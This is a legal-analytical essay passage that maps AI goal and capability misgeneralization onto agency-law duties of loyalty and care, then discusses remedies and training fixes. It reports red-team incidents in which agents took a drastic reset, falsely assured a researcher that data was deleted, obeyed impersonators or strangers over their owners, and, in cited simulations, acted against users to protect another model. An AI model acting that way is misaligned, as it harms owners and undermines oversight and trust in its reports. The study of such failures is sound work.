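Some writers on AI already accept that an agent can be disloyal without self-interest. Riedl and Desai consider a shopping agent disloyal for following a cause it had absorbed in training. Cheong and colleagues describe how an AI agent can end up serving an outsider. A human agent usually does this for a bribe, a promise of future business or personal convenience. An AI agent can do it without any inducement, because it can't reliably verify who its user is and its training rewards responsiveness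 to whatever instructions it reads. Cheong and colleagues conclude that technical limitations "manifest as disloyal behavior, even in the absence of any self-interested motive".

The defence is weakest in claiming that the origin of the wrong question doesn't matter. The court in *Mothew* found the solicitor loyal even though he helped the buyers at the lender's expense, just as he would have if he had preferred them. A system that looks for the cheapest flight because it believes every user wants it is trying to work out what is best for the user, though it gets this wrong, and so would satisfy Lionel Smith's test of loyalty. The defence works only for a system that ignores the user's wishes, so anyone who relies on it needs evidence beyond the bookings.

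The case against treating goal misgeneralization as a breach of loyalty starts with the system's lack of a rival interest. The price-seeking system gains nothing from cheap fares and never chose them over its user. Training gave it a rule that fitted the examples, and might have given it the right one instead. The lender in *Infields* failed because disloyalty had to be deliberate, and an honest error about what a client wants is ordinarily treated as negligence. Strict loyalty rules also can't deter an AI agent, which, as Cheong and colleagues point out, has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

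Liability can still deter the company that trains the system, keeps the commission and faces the temptation. The law also sometimes finds disloyalty where there is no rival interest. The neglectful Delaware director is disloyal even though he gains nothing, and a fiduciary who acts for two clients with conflicting interests needs their consent even if he treats both well.

Some AI systems do have something that resembles a rival interest. In simulations with models from six developers, Anthropic distinguishes harmful compliance, where a model carries out a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where it pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, such as protecting another model. A model that disobeys its user to protect another model puts something ahead of the user's wishes. A system that learned to sort flights by price may have nothing like this.

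The opponent therefore has the better argument about a system that follows a proxy unwittingly, and the defender has the better argument about a system that represents its user's wishes and acts against them. The two systems differ in knowledge, which often decides the legal question. Neither definition of goal misgeneralization mentions knowledge, so both systems would count as the same kind of AI failure.

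### What counts as careful

Matching capability misgeneralization to the duty of care looks safer, but it depends on a standard that does not yet exist for AI agents. Cheong and colleagues explain that licensing exams, malpractice cases, professional codes, peer review and insurance prices have gradually established what a competent broker or surgeon does. AI agents have no comparable institutions. They have benchmarks, but developers use these to compare and improve models. A high score shows that a model can do certain tasks under certain conditions, but a court can't use it to determine which errors a careful AI agent might still make.

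Identifying capability misgeneralization requires no such standard, because the system is compared with its own performance in training. The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose human travel agents misread an arrival time in 1 of every 200 bookings. If a system made this error once in 5,000 bookings in training and now makes it once in 1,000, it has lost competence but is still five times as reliable as the agents. Another system that has always made the error once in 50 bookings has lost no competence, but it errs four times as often as they do.

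Even a known human error rate would not settle what the law should expect. A court usually judges a particular act, and a travel agent who misreads a clearly displayed arrival time may well be careless that day, even if her record is good. Judging an AI system in the same way would make each of its rare errors a breach, while judging it by its error rate would excuse them all. Cheong and colleagues add that AI errors don't resemble a competent person's occasional lapses. They cite an evaluation of 14 leading agents, published in early 2026, which found that reliability had improved less than accuracy over 18 months. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again.

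A court could partly make up for the missing standard by comparing the system with a human doing the same job. It could also hold a provider to its own advertising, since *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that companies claim advanced competence when they market their agents as able to handle complex tasks. A court would not need a precise standard for the worst failures, because they would fall below any plausible one.

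Courts could instead judge the care that the company took in building and testing the system. This approach is more familiar, but it no longer ties the duty of care to capability, because carelessness can produce wrong goals as readily as missing skills. For example, a provider that trained its system only on bargain hunters, and never tested it on a user with a deadline, may have been careless, and the result is a misgeneralized goal. Carelessness may also be hard to prove. Cheong and colleagues note that, without internal records, the same harmful output could reflect too little testing, a risk that the company knowingly took, or a restriction that it imposed to prevent something worse.

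### Incidents with deployed agents

The labels are easier to judge against real failures. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, file storage, a command line and access to Discord, a chat service. Each had an owner who had set it up and controlled it. The researchers wanted to find out which failures were possible, not how often they occurred.

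One researcher, who was not the owner, emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting messages. She kept pressing, and it suggested resetting its whole email set-up, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash checked with her. The reset left Ash without access to email, and the owner had to reinstall the software. Ash had said that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Cheong and colleagues describe this as the reset of an entire mail server. The revised online version of *Agents of Chaos* says only that Ash destroyed its own mail application.

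Carelessness is the natural label, because Ash chose a drastic method that didn't work and failed to check the result. It could have suggested that the researcher change her password instead. But disobedience fits too, because Ash asked the wrong person for permission, acted without its owner's authority, and protected a stranger's secret to its owner's detriment. Shapira and colleagues think Ash did not realise that the owner would also lose access to the software. An investigator could check by showing copies of Ash the conversation up to the reset and asking whether the owner would lose access and whether he would approve. If the copies consistently answered that he would lose access and would not approve, that would point towards conscious disregard.

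In another incident, Ash published a document that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them demanded that it delete the names. Ash removed them from its memory file and daily logs and said that the record was gone, but the names remained in the text of its current session, which it could still read. Cheong and colleagues conclude that Ash was not deliberately deceptive, because it did not understand the difference between stored memory and the session. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash explained the difference accurately after another researcher caught the inconsistency. Both accounts could be largely right if Ash could explain the difference when asked but failed to apply it when it gave the assurance. Carelessness would then be the closest label, as it was for the models that measured each block only once.

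The duties of loyalty and care also fit this false assurance badly because an agent owes them to the principal, and the researcher was not Ash's principal. A human agent in Ash's position might be liable to the researcher for misrepresentation, but that liability is separate from these duties. Ash had deleted part of its memory and agreed to leave its owner's server because someone else demanded it. When the owner told Ash that the server was its own, it immediately agreed to stay, which is evidence against any settled preference for the researcher. An investigator could test whether the assurance was a lie by asking copies of Ash, just before they gave it, whether they could still see the names. If they said yes and then gave the assurance anyway, carelessness would no longer explain it.

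The right label for the agent that complied with a stranger's request depends on when it recognised that it should consult its owner. Cheong and colleagues describe it as recognising this and complying anyway, which would be a clear case of conscious disregard. A conversation that Shapira and colleagues reproduce allows a milder reading. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira, two agents with the same owner, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents later discussed the requests, Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira then said that they needed their owner's guidance. Mira explained that it had trusted the research context and had become comfortable with small requests.

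If this is the incident that Cheong and colleagues mean, the label depends on when Mira recognised that it should ask. If it knew before moving the file, it acted in bad faith or at least knowingly disobeyed, whereas if it realised only afterwards, it made a careless judgement about its authority. The best evidence would be Mira's reasoning from just before it moved the file. Mira also promised to refuse such requests in future, but the online version of *Agents of Chaos* notes that Mira's memory files contain no lasting record of the new policy. A human who broke such a promise would look much worse the second time, but a second lapse by Mira would be evidence of bad faith only if it could still read the promise.

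Ash also foresaw a problem without acting on it. When a researcher asked it to keep watching a file, it started two background programs that would run forever and announced that the set-up was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it listed wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop. It then left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version. Its answer shows that it could foresee the problem in a hypothetical case, but not that it connected the problem with the programs it had already started. If it had identified those two programs as a danger and still left them running, its conduct would have been worse than careless.

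An incident with an agent called Quinn is closer to the commission case, because the provider seems to have interfered. Researchers asked Quinn about politically sensitive subjects, including the 20-year prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Quinn began to answer, but its replies repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error", which Shapira and colleagues attribute to the provider, the Chinese company that hosts the model. Because the model's weights are open, an investigator could run it on another company's computers. If its answers were complete there, that would suggest the provider had caused the errors, and there would be no misgeneralization to explain. The provider would be disloyal only if it owed Quinn's owner a duty of loyalty.

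Ash and Mira, by contrast, both did what someone other than their owner wanted. Shapira and colleagues observe that the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively. This could be a proxy goal. The person talking to a chatbot is usually also the person it should serve, so training may not distinguish "help your principal" from "help whoever is talking". Shapira and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness contributed, but they also point to a lack of ability, since the agents had no reliable way to tell owners from other people.

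The impersonation tests suggest that both explanations may be needed. When a researcher took the display name of Ash's owner in an existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's ID was wrong and refused to obey. When the researcher used the same name in a new private channel, Ash accepted it and deleted its own files on request. Ash was apparently trying to obey its owner but misidentified them, which is a failure of capability and, in a human, would probably be carelessness.

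Mistaken identity does not explain Mira's compliance, because Mira knew it was dealing with a research correspondent. Lack of ability is also a weaker explanation, since Doug refused the same request and both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, although their memories and instructions may have differed. An investigator could repeat such requests after giving the agents each speaker's verified identity and role. If the agents then refused strangers, their earlier compliance was probably a failure of capability. If they still complied, it would become more likely that they had a goal of pleasing whoever is talking. Even then, "disobedience" would be a safer label than "disloyalty" without evidence that the agents knew their owners would object.

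## Choosing a response when the cause is uncertain

The provider of the travel system has to respond to the £80 booking before anyone can be sure what caused it. More users will ask for flights tomorrow, and replaying the booking or questioning copies of the system may never show the cause. A wrong guess can do harm, because a repair that fixes one fault can make the other worse.

### Why the diagnosis changes the remedy

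*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that plans with two learned models. A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the state that follows an action, and a reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward in a state. Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the system would plan more competently for the wrong result.

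Suppose the provider reacts to the late arrival by giving the travel system better flight data and more practice at searching. A system that misread the time zone should now make fewer late bookings, but one that seeks the lowest price may now book a £70 flight landing at 23:00 that it used to overlook. If it already found the cheapest fare every time, better searching would not change its choice.

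In law, how a breach is classified affects what the principal can claim. According to DeMott's *Disloyal Agents* (2007), a breach of loyalty gives the principal a wider range of remedies than a breach of the duties of performance. A careless agent owes compensation for the loss that the principal can prove, while a disloyal agent may instead have to hand over the gain under the profit rule, a remedy called an account of profits. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Rukhadze*, compensation in equity depends on what would have happened but for the breach, whereas an account of profits does not.

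Whether a failure breaches the duty of loyalty or the duty of care doesn't always change how much the user can claim. If the user who arrived late lost £150 and the provider earned a £4 commission, the user would claim the £150 under either duty. In the example with the punctual flight and the secret £6 commission, the user would recover money only by claiming for disloyalty.

### How the law acts without proof of motive

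Principals often cannot tell why an agent failed. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, gives the example of an estate agent who cannot find a buyer at the owner's asking price. The agent may have been lazy, the owner may have asked too much, or the market may have slumped, and the owner can seldom find out which. Economists call this hidden action. Paying by results only partly solves it. An agent on a 5% commission earns $50 by raising the price by $1,000, so she will not put in an extra $100 worth of effort to do it, even though the owner would gain.

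The law deals with this uncertainty by making some of the hidden facts irrelevant. A court can enforce the ban on undisclosed conflicts of interest without deciding whether the conflict influenced the agent, although the ban also rules out some deals that would have benefited the principal.

Making a fiduciary give up its profits from a breach supports the ban. Sitkoff points out that compensation deters a breach only if the fiduciary gains less than the principal loses. Suppose a provider earns a £12 commission by booking a flight that costs the user £5 more than an equally good one. If the provider only had to compensate the user, it could pay £5 and keep £7. If it had to hand over the whole £12, it would do better to disclose the commission beforehand and negotiate to keep part of it.

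Secrecy weakens even this remedy. Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman argued in their 1991 article *The Fiduciary Relationship* that taking the profit is also partly a punishment, which "helps overcome any remaining errors in detecting wrongdoing". Kelly (2022), in *On Disgorgement and Punitive Damages in Trust Law*, quotes this and reports that Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel were not wholly persuaded. They thought the remedy was useful mainly because it pushes the parties to agree their terms explicitly.

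Kelly goes further and proposes multiplying the award when a trustee might escape liability. If users discover only 1 in 20 secret commissions of £12, a provider that hands over each discovered commission pays an average of 60p per commission and keeps £11.40. To remove the expected gain, a court would have to multiply the award by 20, to £240. The multiplier is one divided by the probability of being held liable. Kelly's abstract uses the probability of escaping liability instead, which would not give the result Kelly wants.

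Courts can also shift the burden of proof. In Open Casebook's *Guth v. Loft*, a Delaware case, an executive used his company's money and staff for his own business. A fiduciary with such a conflict must prove that he acted in the utmost good faith. Approval by fully informed directors or shareholders with no stake in the matter can clear him, or at least shift the burden back. Courts divide the burden similarly when they calculate profits. According to a case note by the American law firm Severson, the principal has to prove only roughly what the fiduciary received, and the fiduciary must then prove any expenses to deduct. In both situations, the burden falls on the person with better access to the evidence.

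### Which of these rules can work on an AI system

The travel system has no profits to lose, so the threat of losing them cannot deter it. The ban on conflicts of interest, however, has an engineering counterpart, which in one respect works better than the ban does on people. A human broker can't forget which fund pays her a commission, but a provider can keep commission rates out of the data that its system uses to rank flights. If the provider also keeps them out of the training reward and the prompts, the system has no direct way to favour flights that pay commission. This precaution would not help with a system that seeks the lowest price, because that system needs price data to do its job.

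An account of profits, the remedy most characteristic of the duty of loyalty, has to be ordered against a company, whichever one the law decides should bear the duty. It gives that company little reason to correct a wrong goal that earns it nothing. If the £80 flight paid no commission, the provider gained only its ordinary booking fee, and the user's real complaint is the loss. An account of profits is therefore poorly suited to goal misgeneralization, while compensation, the usual remedy for carelessness, would at least make the provider pay for the late arrival.

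Shifting the burden of proof is more promising. Cheong and colleagues suggest three tools for cases where several companies shaped a system: strict liability for defined kinds of harm, shifting the burden when the defendant controls the evidence, and presumptions that the defendant can rebut. They cite the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which combines strict liability for defects with presumptions that help claimants who lack information. They also want companies to log which of them influenced the system at each stage and when a provider's rule overrode a user's goal.

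Under a presumption of this kind, the provider, which holds the prompts, the training reward and the logs, would have to explain the £80 booking. Even a provider acting in good faith might be unable to do so, because the evidence may fit several causes. The presumption would then decide the case even though the cause was still unknown. That seems defensible where the provider could have kept better records or tested more, but it is a choice about who should bear the uncertainty, not a finding of disloyalty.

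Cheong and colleagues also warn against building undivided loyalty into the system itself. An agent that put its user above everything else might ignore its provider's safety limits.

### Training on the cases that separate the goals

Engineers can try to remove a proxy goal without first proving that the system has one. The simplest method is to train on more varied situations. In the coin game, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough, but that figure does not carry over to other tasks.

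*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare counterexamples can fail to correct a system's behaviour. Standard training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of situations. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the travel system's training users has a deadline, and a booking is worth 1 normally but nothing if it misses the deadline. A system that always books the cheapest fare then falls only 0.001 short of the best possible average. If training stops once a system is within 0.01 of the best, it may never correct that system's behaviour.

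Their alternative looks at regret, the amount by which a policy π falls short of the best policy in a given situation θ:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the average reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary chooses the training situations in which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy learns to reduce it. For the price-seeking system, the adversary would choose only users with deadlines, where the regret is 1. Nobody has to guess the proxy beforehand, because the adversary looks for high regret whatever its cause.

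Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about this. Let α be the share of training situations that separate the proxy from the intended goal, and let ε be how far from the best result training may stop. The first theorem shows that if α is no greater than ε, some policy will count as good enough in training and still pursue the proxy after the shift. Standard training can therefore produce the wrong goal, but the theorem doesn't show how often it will. The second theorem shows that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable stays within ε of the best result under any mix of the available situations.

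The researchers then compared methods in three simple maze games: versions of the corner-cheese and keys-and-chests games, and a third in which the cheese usually lay on a dish. Standard training kept producing the wrong goal until the share of levels that separated it from the right one reached about 10% in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. At 1%, every regret-based method avoided the failure in the corner game. The strongest method avoided it in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001%.

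The strongest method used an exact calculation of the best possible score for each level, which a real developer would not have. A more realistic method estimates that score from the highest one the agent has ever achieved in the level. In the key game, the agent rarely reached a high score by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimated regret for those levels was small. With these estimates, the most flexible adversary did worse in that game than standard training.

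The approach also assumes that developers can create the separating situations and reward the right behaviour in them. A provider can easily invent users with deadlines, but may find it harder to say how much a deadline is worth when the punctual flight costs £900. If its reward is wrong in such cases, the adversary could concentrate training on the error.

A language model can help find the missing situations. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave GPT-4 Turbo records of an agent training in the cheese maze. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the agent failed to distinguish the cheese from its usual location. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, had the model choose between pairs of runs, and used 1,800 of these comparisons to create a new reward. They finished training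 in the original mazes. The agent generalized better for seven of the ten reported sizes of cheese region and equally well for the other three. It did not improve when the cheese was always in the corner, presumably because every route to the corner also led to the cheese and the new reward had nothing to correct.

Retraining may also leave the old goal in place. Brown and Young trained agents in two stages, and the agents kept their old goal even though the second stage was as long as the first. Retraining the travel system on business travellers whose best flight is often the cheapest might even strengthen its preference for low prices, as happened with shared features in those agents. Users for whom the cheapest flight is wrong would make better examples.

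Closer supervision of each step is another option, though it works better for errors of skill than for errors of goal. Some developers train models with feedback on every step of their reasoning instead of only on the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that it catches an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. The travel system might search, sort the fares and pay correctly while pursuing the wrong objective, and a supervisor who checked each step against the one before would find nothing wrong.

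### Asking for help

A system could also stop and ask when it is unsure, as agency law sometimes expects of a human agent. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), using an agent that had learned to run past the coin. They trained a second agent as an expert that the first could ask for the next move. In 1,000 test levels, asking for help always improved the results.

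The agent tended to ask for help too late. When it asked because it was unsure which action to take, it mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. A detector for unusual images or unusual activity inside the network did only about as well as random asking. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the network did not represent the coin at all. If so, a coin in a strange place could not have made the agent uncertain.

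Later work has not solved this problem. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, in 19 environments. The agents had mastered their training tasks but had never worked with the expert before the test. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best possible policy.

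The right response depends largely on what the system is unsure about. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a language model passes a task to a stronger one based on its estimated chance of eventually succeeding. This is a sensible test for missing skill, but it can miss a mistaken goal. A system that seeks the lowest fare, for example, would be confident of success if it judged success by price.

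Asking about the user's wishes addresses the problem more directly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule under which an agent asks a question only if the expected information from the answer outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. Suppose the travel system could ask whether the user has a deadline. If it assigns a 30% chance to a deadline, the expected information is about 0.88 bits. If it assigns a 0.1% chance, the expected information is about 0.01 bits, and it will hardly ever ask. A system that wrongly assumes all users want the lowest price will therefore fail to ask the users who do have deadlines.

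The theoretical model in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) has a related limit. Its agent learns only from a mentor and should need the mentor less often over time. The model assumes that what the mentor would do in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. Two travel requests might differ only in a calendar entry and still need different flights, so the assumption holds only if the system's measure of similarity gives that entry enough weight.

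The provider can decide when the system must ask for confirmation, instead of relying on the system to detect its own uncertainty. For example, the provider could require confirmation whenever a flight lands after a calendar entry starts, and also at random to catch problems that nobody foresaw.

### A worked decision

Such a requirement narrows the system's authority, and a calculation shows when that is worth doing. Let p be the probability that the system has a wrong goal, and assume that otherwise it lacks a skill. Expected harm is then (1 − p) times the harm if the skill is missing plus p times the harm if the goal is wrong. The harm figures below are invented.

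| Response | Harm if skill is missing | Harm if the goal is wrong | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 40 | 10 + 30p |
| Train for more skill | 2 | 60 | 2 + 58p |
| Narrow the system's authority | 6 | 10 | 6 + 4p |

Narrowing does better than training when 6 + 4p is less than 2 + 58p, or when p exceeds 4/54 (about 0.07). Training becomes worse than doing nothing once p exceeds 8/28 (about 0.29). Narrowing always does better than doing nothing. With these figures, an investigator who puts the probability of a wrong goal at 0.15 and a colleague who puts it at 0.9 should both narrow the system's authority, so they can act without settling their disagreement.

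They may still have reason to keep investigating. If p is 0.2, narrowing the system's authority has an expected harm of 6.8. If they knew the cause, they would train the system when it lacked skill and narrow its authority when its goal was wrong, for an expected harm of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. A conclusive diagnosis could therefore reduce expected harm by up to 3.2. An inconclusive one would reduce it by less, and a test that could not change their choice would not reduce it at all.

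The largest omission is the value lost by narrowing. Sitkoff notes that limiting an agent's power protects the principal from misconduct but also prevents the agent from doing useful things. A travel system that needs approval for every purchase might miss a fare that lasts ten minutes. If the lost value is v, narrowing costs 6 + 4p + v and does better than training only when p exceeds (4 + v)/54. Raising v from 0 to 5 raises that threshold from about 0.07 to 0.17. With v at 15, doing nothing is the best of the three responses when p is between about 0.29 and 0.42.

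The example also leaves out retraining aimed at the goal, and it assumes that exactly one of two causes is present. A system might have both faults, or it might have the skill and fail to use it. If the provider's commission caused the booking, narrowing the system's authority would not change the provider's incentive. Averages also don't distinguish many small losses from one irreversible loss, and the risk of an irreversible loss would favour narrowing even at a low p.

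The provider can lose less value by restricting the system only where the two goals diverge. The system could buy without asking when the cheapest flight lands well before the user's next appointment, and ask first otherwise. A separate program should compare the times, because a system that misreads time zones would misapply the rule.
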